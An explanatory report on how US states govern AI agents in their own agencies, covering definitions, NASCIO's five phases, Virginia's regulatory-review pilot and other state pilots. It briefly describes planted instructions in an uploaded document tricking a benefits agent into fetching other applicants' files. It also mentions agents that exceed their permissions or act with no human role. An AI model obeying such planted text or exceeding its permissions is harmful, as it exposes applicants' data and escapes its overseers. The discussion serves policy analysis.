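# How US State Governments Govern Agentic AI in Their Own Agencies

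## What is an AI agent in a state agency, and who can set rules for it?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions in other systems with limited human intervention. In a US state agency, an agent might check a benefit application, write to the applicant about a missing document and send the file to the right office. Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to a prompt and leaves the action to a person. States took up generative AI first. By 2025, 90 percent of them had started pilot projects with it, according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the heads of the states' central IT offices. Only eight states told the association that they had any agents in production.

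A governor can set rules for AI agents in state agencies by executive order, a central IT office by policy, and a legislature by statute. Each covers a different set of offices. Whether any of these rules applies to an agent depends first on how the state defines an agent.

### Two definitions

Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) binds most of the state's executive agencies. It defines agentic AI as systems that autonomously pursue complex goals, take actions with limited human intervention and adapt their approach to feedback from their surroundings.

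A chatbot that explains how to apply for help with heating bills does not meet that description. Neither does older rule-based automation, such as a program that rejects every application with an income above a limit, because someone wrote both the trigger and the result in advance. An agent told to "get this application ready for a decision" has to work out the steps, such as reading the pay stub, noticing that a page is missing, writing to the applicant, and trying another approach if the applicant doesn't reply.

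Oregon's policy excludes rule-based "if, then" systems, ordinary statistics, and systems that use only machine learning. Agencies have used such systems for years, and a policy that covered every spreadsheet would be hard to apply. But the exclusions are based on the type of technology, not its effect on people, so the policy doesn't cover a fixed formula even when it can refuse a family's application just as finally as an agent can.

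NASCIO compares generative and agentic AI in a table adapted from a business book by Pascal Bornet and colleagues. The table describes agentic systems as ones that plan and carry out many steps, keep a lasting memory of past interactions, connect deeply with databases and other software, and learn as they go. Oregon's definition does not include memory or connections to other software.

The two also differ on how much human involvement an agent can have and still be an agent. Oregon describes this involvement as "limited". NASCIO's table inconsistently describes agents as working "without human intervention" in one row and with "minimal human input" in another. A strict reading of "without human intervention" would exclude an agent that waits for a caseworker's approval, although the same report treats such software as the start of agentic AI.

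The definitions also differ on learning. Oregon uses the word "adapt", which can cover a change within a single task, as when a database rejects a query and the agent tries a different one. NASCIO describes a system that refines its behavior from one interaction to the next. Many commercial agents adapt within a task but don't learn much between interactions, because the underlying model stays fixed until the developer retrains it and the agent's memory is just a file of stored notes.

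Oregon's definition seems better for writing rules because it is based on what the system does. Its weak point is the word "complex", since it is unclear whether a task like filing a help-desk ticket counts as a complex goal. This ambiguity matters little in Oregon, because the policy covers both generative and agentic systems, including components inside other software. If a state put extra duties only on agents, every vendor would have a reason to call its product's goals simple.

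### One application, five phases

NASCIO's report, by Amy Glasscock, sketches five phases a state might go through as it moves from AI that helps with drafting to agents that start work without being asked. The phases are a forecast, and nobody has measured states against them. They are mainly useful for showing how gradual the change can be. An agency may end up with an agent by giving an existing tool permission to do more, without ever buying a product labeled "agent".

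In an invented example, a cook who has lost her job applies to a state program that helps with heating bills. The program's income limit is $3,000 a month. Her last monthly pay stub shows $3,400, but $900 of that is a payout for unused vacation, which the program does not count, so her countable income is $2,500 and she qualifies. Suppose the AI wrongly takes $3,400 as her income at every phase.

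In **Phase 1, assistive generative AI**, a caseworker asks an AI tool to summarize the application. The tool writes the summary, and the caseworker does everything else, including making the decision. Suppose the summary lists the wrong income. She will catch the error if she opens the pay stub, but she may not open it when she is busy.

**Phase 2: context-aware generative AI.** The software now keeps track of a conversation and draws on the agency's own manuals. Before applying, the cook types $3,400 into the agency's public chatbot, which replies that she is probably over the limit. She still makes the decision herself, and she decides not to apply. This may be the hardest of the five failures to find, because the agency has no application or denial on file and she has nothing to appeal.

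In **Phase 3, task-level automation**, the AI takes limited actions inside set boundaries, which NASCIO calls the "subtle tipping point" into agentic AI. It fills in the cook's form from the pay stub she uploaded and routes it to the queue for applicants over the limit. A caseworker then reviews the form and approves or rejects the result. The danger is that the caseworker checks only the completed form and never looks at the pay stub. The caseworker may also not see every form. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), which defines what counts as human review of an AI system's work, checking a sample can be enough for repetitive jobs such as reading text from scanned pages. Oregon calls for more detailed review plans for higher-risk uses, and a benefits case would need one.

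**Phase 4: stateful, multi-step workflows.** "Stateful" means that the agent keeps its place in a case across weeks and systems. In one of NASCIO's examples, an agent guides a citizen's application from intake to decision. The agent checks the cook's wages in another database, requests a utility bill, works out eligibility and prepares a denial letter. People provide oversight, deal with exceptions and hold final authority. But an applicant over the income limit is not an exception, so the letter can go out unread unless the agency requires a person to approve each denial. Oregon would not permit that. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) rules out decisions without appropriate human review, and any AI that evaluates eligibility needs the state chief information officer's approval.

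Phase 4 also creates a security problem that drafting tools mostly don't have. Because the agent can open records and send messages, someone might trick it into fetching other applicants' files by planting instructions in an uploaded document. NASCIO warns that a single compromise can spread across systems before a person notices.

**Phase 5: proactive and adaptive agents.** Suppose a caseworker corrected the mistake and the cook got her grant. In spring, the agent checks wage records without being asked, finds the $3,400, opens a review and writes to ask her for proof of income within ten days. If the letter goes to an old address and the agency treats her silence as a refusal, she loses the grant in a review that no employee started. NASCIO gives people a stated role in each of the first four phases but none in the fifth.

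NASCIO puts this phase last because it raises the most questions about governance and risk. In StateScoop's *State governments are starting to pursue agentic AI*, an article on the report from March 2026, Glasscock did not expect agents to be "making all the decisions any time soon". The article lists old computer systems and cautious officials as obstacles. Neither limits what agents themselves can do, so a state with newer systems and a bolder IT office could reach the phases sooner.

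### Who can set the rules

Six authorities can set rules for AI agents in state agencies, and how much power each has depends on the state. Williams and Sevor (2024), in *Governors' Emergency Powers*, caution that separation-of-powers questions need to be answered state by state. Power is usually divided as follows.

| Authority | Instrument | What it can do | How it comes undone | What escapes it |
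|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Executive order | Direct agencies, start or stop a pilot | A later governor rescinds it, or a statute overrides it | Separately elected officers, many boards and universities |
| State chief information officer (CIO) | Statewide policy | Set conditions for using AI across agencies | The CIO rewrites it | Offices outside the CIO's legal powers |
| Legislature | Statute, budget | Create duties, rights and penalties; give or withhold money | Another statute, or a court ruling | Systems outside the statute's definitions |
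| Purchasing office | Contract terms | Make a vendor promise tests, logs or access | The contract ends or the parties amend it | Tools that an agency builds itself or gets free |
| Auditor | Audit report | Expose a broken rule or a bad result | The agency ignores it | Whatever the auditor does not choose to examine |
| Courts | Judgment | Halt a practice, order a new hearing | A higher court reverses it | Harm that nobody sues over |

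Governors can set rules the fastest, by issuing executive orders. The legal scholar Miriam Seifter (2015) argued that governors have gained powers over their agencies that presidents lack, while other state institutions provide only limited checks. An executive order with a proper legal basis has the force of law, as LexisNexis (2021) explains, though most states authorize orders only for certain purposes, which ordinarily include running the executive branch. The legal basis varies by state. In the Council of State Governments' *Gubernatorial Executive Orders*, a compilation from a 2023 survey, South Carolina's governor relies on statute and California's on implied authority, while Arizona's can act broadly as long as no statute conflicts.

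Some legislatures review certain orders before they take effect. In Alaska, according to a fact sheet from the Wyoming Legislature (2024), an order that changes the executive branch and needs the force of law goes to both houses, which normally have 60 days of a regular session to consider it. This rule probably wouldn't apply to an order that only told agencies how to use software.

A governor can issue an order quickly, but a successor can drop it just as quickly. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a pilot in which an agentic tool would scan the state's regulations for conflicts and redundancies. By March 2026, StateScoop reported, the order was no longer on the state's website, and the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, had not said whether the work would continue. Removing an order from a website does not repeal it, but it leaves agencies unsure whether to follow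 it. Virginia is also the only state that bars its governor from serving consecutive terms, so a new governor takes over responsibility for every order within four years.

A CIO's policy is less visible but often matters more from day to day. Its force comes from statute. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 276A* (2025) gives the CIO the power to adopt rules, policies and standards for information technology, and agencies must comply with them. The chapter defines that technology to include "present and future forms" of software, so the CIO could issue an AI policy without waiting for an AI law. The policy is also easy to change. The CIO serves at the governor's pleasure, and although formal rules go to a joint legislative committee before adoption, the statute has no such step for policies. The AI policy of June 2026 replaced an interim memo that was four months old.

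Many states have also appointed a chief AI officer or something similar, but the job's authority is often limited. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*, reported on a NASCIO survey of 33 states and territories. Of the officials who responded, 72 percent had jurisdiction over all executive agencies, but only 44 percent could set statewide AI policy on their own and just over half could enforce it. CIOs created most of the posts without a statute or executive order, so presumably a CIO could also abolish them.

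None of these instruments covers every office. Oregon's AI policy excludes the Secretary of State and the State Treasurer. Both are elected, and the Oregon Legislature has them write their own technology policies, which must match the CIO's "to the extent possible". If the cook were claiming unclaimed property from Oregon's Treasury, the same agent making the same mistake would fall under different rules. The section that gives the CIO oversight of state technology also excludes public universities. Voters in most states elect the secretary of state, attorney general and treasurer, according to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*, and in 14 states they also elect the head of the education department. A legislature can usually write duties that cover all these offices, but a governor generally cannot.

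Purchasing officers have a different kind of power because they can refuse to sign a contract. In Oregon, they must follow the CIO's rules when they buy technology. But a purchasing review happens when the state buys something, and an agent may arrive later, when a vendor adds new abilities to software the agency already owns. For example, Oregon law generally requires an outside quality review of technology projects worth more than $5 million, but it does not count a routine update to an existing system as a project.

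Auditors and courts act later still. Governors have little say over who heads the state's audit office, which helps make its findings credible, but its reports are not binding. In Oregon the auditor is the Secretary of State, one of the two officers the AI policy does not cover. Courts can give orders and enforce due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before government takes away a benefit. But someone has to bring a case, and the cook would struggle to sue over a misread pay stub if she never learned which income figure the agency used.

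### Three tests for a rule

A statute that required only "responsible AI" would bind every agency but change very little, so a rule's value depends on more than whether it is binding. Three tests help identify which rules would have made a difference to the cook.

Oversight requires that a person can see what the agent is about to do and stop it. Oregon's standard for human review is that a responsible person confirms that an output is correct and is willing to stand behind it. That works well for a letter, but an agent's output may be a changed record or a closed case. The reviewer therefore has to see it before it takes effect, with supporting documents such as a pay stub at hand and enough time to read them. An approval button is weak evidence of oversight if a caseworker has 200 approvals to get through in a morning.

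Testing means the agency measures the agent's performance before and during use. For the heating program, staff could run the agent on past applications with known answers, count how often it gets the income right, and separately check its results on pay stubs with unusual items such as vacation payouts. They would repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. Once the agent is in use, it also helps to count the denials that caseworkers or appeals reverse, though this count leaves out everyone who gave up after talking to the chatbot.

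Accountability means that someone in the agency, identified by name or by office, has to answer for the result and cannot pass the blame to the vendor or the software. It also means redress for the person affected. For the cook, that would be a notice showing the $3,400 figure, a way to correct it, an appeal to a human being, and the heating money she should have had in January.

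## What are agencies using agents for, and what have pilots shown?

State officials have publicly described projects that use agents for tasks such as comparing regulations with statutes, assigning complaints and filling in forms. Most of these projects are pilots or proposals. Virginia's review of its regulations is the best documented, but the state's final report gives no figure for how often the agents were wrong.

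### How many states use agents

Eight states told NASCIO in late 2025 that they had agents in production. NASCIO collected the count while researching its annual list of state CIOs' top priorities. Amy Glasscock, who wrote its report on agents, told StateScoop that the count came from a survey of members but declined to name the states, so outsiders cannot check what the eight are running.

NASCIO's report also leaves out how many CIOs answered and what definition of an agent they used. One CIO might count a chatbot that files a help-desk ticket, while another counts only software that carries a case from start to finish. The number could be too low, since a CIO may not know that a vendor has added an agent to a product the state already owns. The figure is also a year old, and this technology changes quickly.

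NASCIO has firmer numbers on generative AI. *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) covered 51 state and territory CIOs in the summer of 2025. Nearly all reported pilots and 86 percent reported proofs of concept, but only 25 percent had dedicated funding. The survey does not include a count of agents. In *New Report Reveals How GenAI Can Elevate Citizen Experience in State Government*, NASCIO's summary of research with the consulting firm Accenture, 6 percent of CIOs reported mature generative AI at scale.

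The same research found that 23 percent of CIOs were using "virtual agents and chatbots" at scale. A virtual agent in this sense is usually a chatbot that answers questions, so the 23 percent is not comparable to the eight.

The evidence about benefits, unemployment and tax has a similar problem. *State of the States 2026* (Robinson, 2026) charted the parts of state government that had AI in production, including human services, labor and unemployment, and tax and revenue. The chart covers AI of every kind, so a tax department could appear on it without using any agents. Doug Robinson, NASCIO's executive director, also listed the most common uses of generative AI. His examples from licensing, unemployment and benefits were chatbots and virtual assistants, which can mislead applicants but do not process their applications.

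### Virginia's review of its regulations

In 2022, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, created an Office of Regulatory Management and told agencies to cut their regulatory requirements, meaning the things their regulations oblige or forbid people to do, by 25 percent. Three years later the office hired Vulcan Technologies, a startup only months old, to look for further cuts with AI agents. According to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*, the pilot cost $150,000 and ran from May 1 to August 1, 2025. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, told Route Fifty that the company had undercut the consulting firm Deloitte by a factor of ten (*Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*, 2025). A contract that small probably left little room for an outside evaluation.

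Youngkin signed Executive Order 51, which was supposed to launch the pilot, on July 11, about ten weeks after the pilot had begun. According to the announcement, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), agencies had already "streamlined" 26.8 percent of their requirements.

The AI did not produce that number. The governor's office had announced it three days earlier as the product of three years' work. Jonathan Wolfson, an adviser to Vulcan, told Reason that before the pilot, Virginia "went line by line" through its regulations. The pilot had started when the number was announced, but agencies still had to respond to the pilot's report.

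Vulcan first put regulations, statutes and court decisions into one database, with software that checks for changes in the text. Its tool, Justinian, then split the regulations into separate provisions. Jones described thousands of agents running at once, working out what the state could change and drafting new wording (VPM News, *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state*, 2025).

For each provision, the agents had to work out how much choice the statute left to the agency. Reeve Bull, who directed the regulatory office during the pilot, explains this in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* with the example of a fee. If a statute requires an agency to charge $100, the fee is mandatory and only the legislature can change it. If the statute requires a fee but doesn't set the amount, the amount is discretionary. If the agency charges $200 where the statute allows $100, or cites a statute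 that the legislature has repealed, the provision may have no legal authority, and the agency has to fix it.

Besides tracing authority, the tool looked for overlapping rules, estimated costs and benefits, and compared Virginia's regulations with those of other states. Bull suggests that if Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession and has no worse results, Virginia should ask whether its own requirement is too high.

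Jones told Reason that the tool is "neutral", like an administrative lawyer who finds the law behind a regulation. That description is fair when the question is whether a statute is still in force, but less convincing for discretionary rules, where someone has to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost. Jones also told VPM News that the company began with the idea that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state". The searches Bull describes are all for things to cut, merge or shorten. A state could use the same technology to look for statutory duties that an agency never carried out, but Bull does not mention that use.

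Justinian arguably counts as an agent because it carried out a long chain of steps without a person directing each one. But it produced only reports and drafts, and it could not change a regulation. NASCIO's report prints its note on Virginia next to Phase 3, where AI starts to take limited actions, but does not assign the pilot to a phase. The tool's permissions fit Phase 1 or 2 better, where AI produces material and people act on it.

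### Who checked the tool's work

Bull described the tool to VPM News as "another set of eyes". Agencies received its reports and decided what to cut. A spokesman for Youngkin told Fox News that a person always made the final decision, as an earlier executive order on AI required. Agencies had four weeks to report their planned changes, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*.

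Changing a regulation then usually required ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment. A mistake by the tool would have to get past agency staff, the governor's reviewers and any attentive member of the public before it changed what people had to do. The cook who applied for heating money in the earlier example had much less protection, because a single wrong income figure could send her file to the wrong queue the same day.

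Four weeks is not long, though. Virginia's Department of Housing and Community Development alone began with 161,262 requirements, most of them in building and fire codes. An employee reading one requirement a minute would need more than a year of full-time work to finish. Staff would probably have checked only the provisions that the tool flagged. They could catch a false alarm that way but would have little chance of noticing a conflict that the tool had missed.

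Bull argues that people can review AI output far faster than they could produce it themselves. That is surely true of some outputs, such as a finding that a fee exceeds the amount in a particular statute, which an employee can check by opening the statute. But if the tool reports that no statute authorizes the fee, the employee has to search for one, which is the slow job the AI was meant to take over.

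The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (January 16, 2026) explains that Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them. They tend to leave out provisions in the state budget act and almost never cite federal law. When the citations are incomplete, the tool has to scan all state and federal law, which takes a long time and is "prone to producing false positives".

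Suppose an agency charges $300 for an inspection and its regulation cites a statute allowing $200. The budget act raised the limit to $300 two years ago, but nobody updated the citation. The tool flags the fee as unlawful. Resolving the flag takes an hour if the agency's lawyer remembers the budget act, but if the lawyer who knew about it has retired, the agency may give up a fee it could legally charge.

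The office recommended that agencies add full citations, which seems sensible whether or not they use AI. Its report does not give the number of false positives or the share of flags that agencies rejected. Agencies were deciding which recommendations to accept, so the office could have asked them to record each rejection and the reason.

### What the pilot found

The clearest results are for guidance documents, which explain agencies' regulations. Vulcan's tool scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and suggested cutting most of them by 10 to 50 percent. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management estimated that agencies could remove another 20 percent of the remaining words by accepting some or all of the suggestions. By January, agencies had started on many documents, but many said they had run out of time to do more.

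Shortening a document can remove exceptions that look like clutter but affect who gets help. If an agency in the heating program deleted the sentence telling caseworkers not to count payouts for unused vacation, the next caseworker could add the cook's $900 to her income and refuse her application. The office's report doesn't describe anyone comparing the old and new versions for lost exceptions, which would be necessary to find out whether the suggested cuts were safe.

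The overall reduction in the word count of guidance documents rose from 47.9 percent at the launch to 49.7 percent in January. But the office attributed the final figure almost entirely to deleting whole documents that were outdated or unnecessary, so the tool's suggested edits can have contributed very little to it.

For regulations, the reduction rose from 26.8 to 35.7 percent over the same six months, or by about 30,000 requirements. Some of that increase may be due to the AI tool, but the office's report does not give the tool's share. Agencies had been working on cuts since 2022, and Virginia's standard process for changing a regulation has three stages, so some changes counted in late 2025 presumably began before the pilot.

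The percentage is also a strange measure of what a tool like this can do, because a "streamlined" requirement often still exists. When the state's board for barbers and cosmetologists cut required training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it got credit for eliminating a third of each affected requirement. The housing department had judged 98.5 percent of its requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it based its figure on cost savings instead. It calculated that changes to the residential code saved $24,102 on a typical new house, then divided that by an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of building one, to get a 25.7 percent reduction.

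That percentage of the department's 161,262 requirements is about 41,000, a third of the statewide reduction. The new code took effect in January 2024, more than a year before Vulcan had a contract. A reader who saw "35.7 percent" next to "agentic AI" could wrongly credit the AI with the whole reduction.

The governor's office also claimed savings of $1.2 billion a year at the launch and $1.4 billion by the end. Youngkin's press secretary told Reason that the office had asked each agency to calculate the savings from its own actions. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, warned in VPM News that a large cut in pages may remove text that nobody reads anymore, with little economic benefit. He called for testing several models, or variations on them, and for continued oversight of their performance.

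One comparison in the office's report offers weak evidence about the AI tool. According to the July announcement, the tool would help "the handful of agencies" still short of the 25 percent goal. In January, 20 of the 66 agencies remained short. The Department of Health had reduced its requirements by 0.8 percent and the Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services by 1.8 percent. The tool may have found little to cut in their regulations, or it may have flagged many rules that the agencies judged worth keeping.

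State employees had already spent three years sorting requirements by hand into those the agency could change and those it could not. The office could have tested the tool better by running it on a sample of those requirements, without giving it the employees' answers, and having lawyers settle the disagreements. That would have measured the tool's rates of false alarms and missed conflicts for very little money.

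### The duty to use AI, and how it ended

Executive Order 51 was also meant to make the practice permanent. Virginia law requires agencies to review each regulation every four years. The order directed them to use AI in every review after December 31, 2025, to check whether a statute supports the regulation, whether the regulation conflicts with or repeats other law, how it compares with nearby states' regulations, and whether it could be shorter. Government Technology's *Virginia to Use Agentic AI to Power Review of Regulations* (2025) reports that the order gave both people and AI a role in these reviews.

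The order responded to a real problem. The regulatory office complained that agencies had often skipped the four-year reviews or approved old regulations without any analysis. An AI tool makes it harder for agencies to claim they had no time for the reviews. But the order required agencies to use AI, and the office's final report, which came two weeks after the requirement took effect, included no error rate to justify the requirement.

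The duty lasted six months. On June 30, 2026, Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger, Youngkin's successor, signed *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations*. It took effect the next day and rescinded Executive Order 51, along with all guidance on what it called the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot". The order gives no reason for ending the pilot.

Agencies must still review their regulations every four years and consider whether each one overlaps or conflicts with state or federal law. The attorney general's office checks that a statute authorizes each regulation. These are largely the questions Justinian was built to answer, but the new order neither requires nor forbids agencies to use AI for them.

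Michael Webert, a Republican member of the House of Delegates, criticized the order in Cardinal News (2026) for eliminating the Office of Regulatory Management and several of its requirements. He argues that the state has given up the common baseline for measuring whether regulation is growing or shrinking, though he does not mention AI. If he is right, anyone who studies the pilot later will find it harder to make even a crude before-and-after comparison.

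Other states may still copy it. VPM News named South Carolina and Ohio among the places with similar efforts. But the South Carolina project that Route Fifty described belonged to a political action committee, not a state agency.

### Permits, complaints and payroll

In two other Virginia pilots, the Department of Environmental Quality and the Department of Education were using AI by January 2026 to check whether permit applications were complete and identify what was missing. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management hoped such tools could scan every application first and direct employees to those that needed more attention. The office does not describe either pilot as agentic. If the software sends files to different queues by itself, it belongs in Phase 3, because NASCIO gives routing a document as an example of that phase.

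The office's report gives no results for either pilot, but its table of permits and licenses counts 52,093 applications at the Department of Education. If a tool wrongly marked 1 percent of those as incomplete, about 520 people would be asked for a document they had already sent, and some of them would be waiting for a license they needed to work. Executive Order 17 repealed the regulatory pilot but does not mention these two, so it leaves their future unsettled.

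The office also wanted a chatbot to tell businesses which permits they needed, perhaps starting with food sales, but it ran out of time. According to its report, the job was harder than it looked because a chatbot might tell someone to get two permits when the law requires three. The applicant would have no reason to suspect a mistake until an inspector asked for the third.

The Texas Department of Transportation is testing an agent with TRACK, its complaint management system. NASCIO reports that the department wants to improve how it assigns cases, balances workloads and resolves problems. Assigning a complaint to an employee fits Phase 3. Balancing workloads could fit Phase 5, which includes agents that notice a backlog and move cases on their own. NASCIO does not specify whether an employee approves each assignment, and it gives no results.

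This pilot would be easy to evaluate. The department could let the agent assign a random half of new complaints while employees assigned the rest as usual, then compare how many in each group had to move to another office and how many people complained again about the same problem. Average time to close a case would be a poor measure by itself, because an agent can lower it by closing cases too soon.

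Alaska's proposal is more ambitious. In November 2025, its Department of Administration published a request for information about adding agentic features to myAlaska, the state's online portal. Such a request asks companies what they could offer and does not commit the state to buying anything. The Phase 4 features under consideration include completing multi-step government transactions on a user's behalf, filling in forms, retrieving documents and checking eligibility. The state was also interested in Phase 5 features, such as reminders and recommendations that the system would send without being asked.

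StateScoop included Alaska among early efforts to automate "low-risk tasks". Reminders are low-risk, but an eligibility check may not be, because a wrong answer could discourage the cook from applying, as the chatbot's wrong answer did. A state could reduce that risk by letting the agent fill in the form but always allowing the user to submit it.

Tennessee is looking for a new system with agentic features to run functions such as payroll and purchasing. The state hopes the system will spot payroll anomalies, purchasing delays, compliance risks and possible fraud. It would fall in NASCIO's Phase 5 because it would start this work without a request. But NASCIO's phases combine how much initiative a system takes with how much power it has, and alerting an accountant requires initiative but little power. Such an alert is much less dangerous than many Phase 4 tasks. If the system could also stop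 a suspicious payment, a false alarm could leave an employee without a paycheck.

Delaware's approach does not fit any phase. NASCIO reports that the state launched an AI sandbox initiative in July 2025 to test and encourage agentic AI. Government Technology (2026) describes a more preliminary step, in which the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission approved creating a framework for a sandbox. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, called it a "regulatory sandbox" for products.

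About half of the CIOs in NASCIO's 2025 survey reported a sandbox environment for generative AI. This sounds like a technical sandbox, a closed copy of a computer system where an agency can test software without touching live records. Delaware's is a regulatory sandbox, which usually lets companies try out products under special supervision or relaxed rules. It may help companies develop agents, but the approval of its framework is not evidence that any state agency has used an agent.

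The table sets out the design of each project. "None reported" means that the accounts from NASCIO and the Virginia office give none.

| Project | Status | Nearest phase | Sample | Comparison group | Error measure | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, regulations | Piloted in 2025, rescinded in 2026 | 1 or 2 | All regulations and guidance documents | None reported | None reported | The office that ran it |
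| Virginia, permit applications | Two pilots running in January 2026 | 3, if the software routes files | Applications at two departments, number not reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Texas, complaints | Pilot in early 2026 | 3, possibly 5 | Complaints in TRACK, number not reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Alaska, myAlaska | Proposed | 4 and 5 | No pilot yet | – | – | – |
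| Tennessee, payroll and purchasing | Sought from vendors | 5, for alerts | No pilot yet | – | – | – |
| Delaware, sandbox | Framework approved | None | No agency pilot | – | – | – |

### Time saved and errors missed

Officials and vendors have published far more about speed. NASCIO's comparison of generative and agentic AI, which draws on a business book, credits agents with time savings of 30 to 60 percent. One state CIO told the association that agents make an employee "10 times more productive". The first figure is a business estimate, the second is a hope, and neither was measured in a state pilot.

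Virginia has a generative tool for cost-benefit analysis. In Bull's testing, it produced a very preliminary analysis of a regulation in about 20 seconds and a more thorough one in 15 to 20 minutes. Bull gives no accuracy figures, so these times reflect only the tool's speed. When the tool could not find a source for a figure, it made "an educated guess" and disclosed that it had done so. The disclosure is valuable, but an official cannot tell from it how far off the guess is.

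Here, too, the office could have compared the tool's results with existing work, since state agencies had issued more than a thousand cost-benefit analyses since 2022. Running the tool on a hundred of the regulations they covered would have shown how often its results agreed with the agencies', and a few economists could have looked into the largest differences.

Time savings are even less informative when they are self-reported and the AI is an agent. An employee who uses a drafting tool reads the draft, so she has some idea of its quality. An employee whose agent handles routine files may never open them, in which case she can report how much time she saved but not what happened to the applicants.

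A program measured by staff hours saved can look better when nobody finds its agent's mistakes. Suppose the heating program's agent handles 1,000 applications and saves employees ten minutes on each, or about 167 hours in total. Suppose it also misreads the income of 30 applicants and wrongly refuses them. If caseworkers catch all 30 mistakes and spend an hour correcting each one, the savings fall to about 137 hours. If they catch none, the savings stay at 167 hours and the 30 families go without heating money.

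In NASCIO's research with Accenture, 75 percent of CIOs had serious concerns about using generative AI in direct services to citizens, and accuracy was among the main ones. A heating program could measure its agent's accuracy by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of the agent's files again, including approvals, from the original documents and without seeing the agent's answers.

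## What do governors' orders and statewide policies require?

An agency can choose to recheck a sample of its AI agent's files, but whether it must do so depends mostly on the governor's orders and the central IT office's policies. Nearly every state now has some document of this kind. In NASCIO's 2026 survey of state AI officers, 97 percent reported having AI policies or guidance, and 83 percent had a process for agencies to submit proposed uses for review, according to Fox-Sowell. If all 33 states and territories in the survey answered the question about policies, all but one had policies or guidance.

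NASCIO's 2026 survey of state CIOs found a lower figure, with 78 percent having an AI governance framework, up from 65 percent in 2025. The gap probably comes from the surveys' wording. A one-page memo telling employees not to paste tax records into a chatbot is guidance, but few CIOs would call it a governance framework.

### A policy can leave agents out

Neither survey figure shows how many of these policies cover agents. Georgia has had AI policies for some time, and fellows at the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training program, recently worked with the state's technology authority to look for gaps in them. One gap they found was that the definition of AI did not adequately account for agents, fellow Jordan Loewen-Colón said, according to StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to* (2026). Employees could be unsure whether the rules applied to an agent.

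Even when a policy clearly applies, its requirements may not suit what an agent does. Suppose a state tells employees to check AI-generated text before they send it. That rule covers a denial letter, but if an agent moves the cook's heating application into the queue for people over the income limit, there is no text to check, and the employee can follow the rule without reviewing the move.

Until June 2026, Oregon had interim guidance for generative AI tools, including Microsoft's Copilot and AI embedded in other software, but had not yet adopted its policy that defines agents. A count of states with AI policies that spring would still have included Oregon.

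Washington's *DATA 04 AI Policy* (2025), from WaTech, the state's central technology agency, requires certification from vendors of a "High-Risk Generative AI System". Most current agents run on generative models, so the requirement probably applies to them. But a vendor could argue that its product only processes cases and generates nothing, and a purchasing officer would then have to decide whether it counts as generative.

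Missouri is at an earlier stage. The Missouri Governor's Office's *Executive Order 26-02* requires officials to develop a strategic framework for AI in state operations, but it doesn't yet set rules for how an agency, such as a benefits office, should handle AI agents.

About three quarters of the AI officers in NASCIO's survey said their state uses the AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework helps organizations identify and manage risks such as inaccuracy, bias and weak security. A state can follow it closely and still not decide which actions an agent may take without human approval.

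Advice on that question is becoming easier to find. The Urban Institute, a research organization, released a nonbinding playbook on agentic AI for state and local leaders in September 2026 (Levinson, 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*).

### Utah's order on "rogue AI agents"

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed an executive order on AI in state agencies on October 6, 2026, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*. The Utah Department of Commerce's news page dates the signing October 30, but that must be a mistake, because KSL covered the signing on October 6 and Huntsman (2026) reported it the next morning in *Cox Signs Order To Establish “Pro-Human” AI Framework*.

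The state's official list, the Utah Office of Administrative Rules' *Executive Documents*, does not include the order. The list has entries up to November 17, but its most recent executive order is from September 21. A delay is not unusual, since an order Cox signed on August 10 did not appear in the state's bulletin until October 15. KSL based its account of the duties on the governor's press release, so the order's wording may be stricter or looser than described here.

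The Department of Government Operations has the largest role. It will lead AI-driven improvements across the state and set up technical safeguards against cybersecurity threats and "rogue AI agents".

The order is unusual because it mentions agents, but the release does not define "rogue". The word could mean an outsider's agent that attacks state systems, or one of the state's own agents that exceeds its permissions. The cook's agent fits neither meaning. It had permission to do the job, which both she and the agency wanted done, but it used the wrong income.

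The provision on human review is closer to her problem. It requires agencies to "actively investigate" automated services for the public, with human review of determinations that affect individual rights. "Investigate" here seems to mean looking for services to automate, so the provision encourages automation on the condition that people review those determinations.

How much that condition protects people depends on what counts as a determination and what counts as a right. Refusing someone a heating grant is clearly a determination, but it may not affect a right, because a program that can run out of money may not entitle anyone to a grant.

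An agent can also do damage before any determination, as when it reopened the cook's case and wrote to her old address. The agent could open the review alone because a review is not a determination. A caseworker who later approved the end of her grant would see in the file that the cook had failed to reply, and would have no obvious reason to question it.

Agencies must also maintain "full transparency" about AI's inputs and its role in decisions. This could be the most useful part of the order. If agencies apply it to individual notices, the cook's letter would show that software had read her income as $3,400, and she could point to the vacation payout. If they only post a web page saying that the department uses AI, she would learn nothing useful.

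The rest of the order is about preparation. Utah's technology and human resources divisions will design AI literacy training for every state agency employee and specialized training for the people who lead AI work in each agency. The Department of Government Operations will also set up a framework for state-endorsed digital identity, meaning credentials that a computer can check for forgery. These credentials could make it harder to apply for benefits in someone else's name, but they don't limit an agent's mistakes about a genuine applicant.

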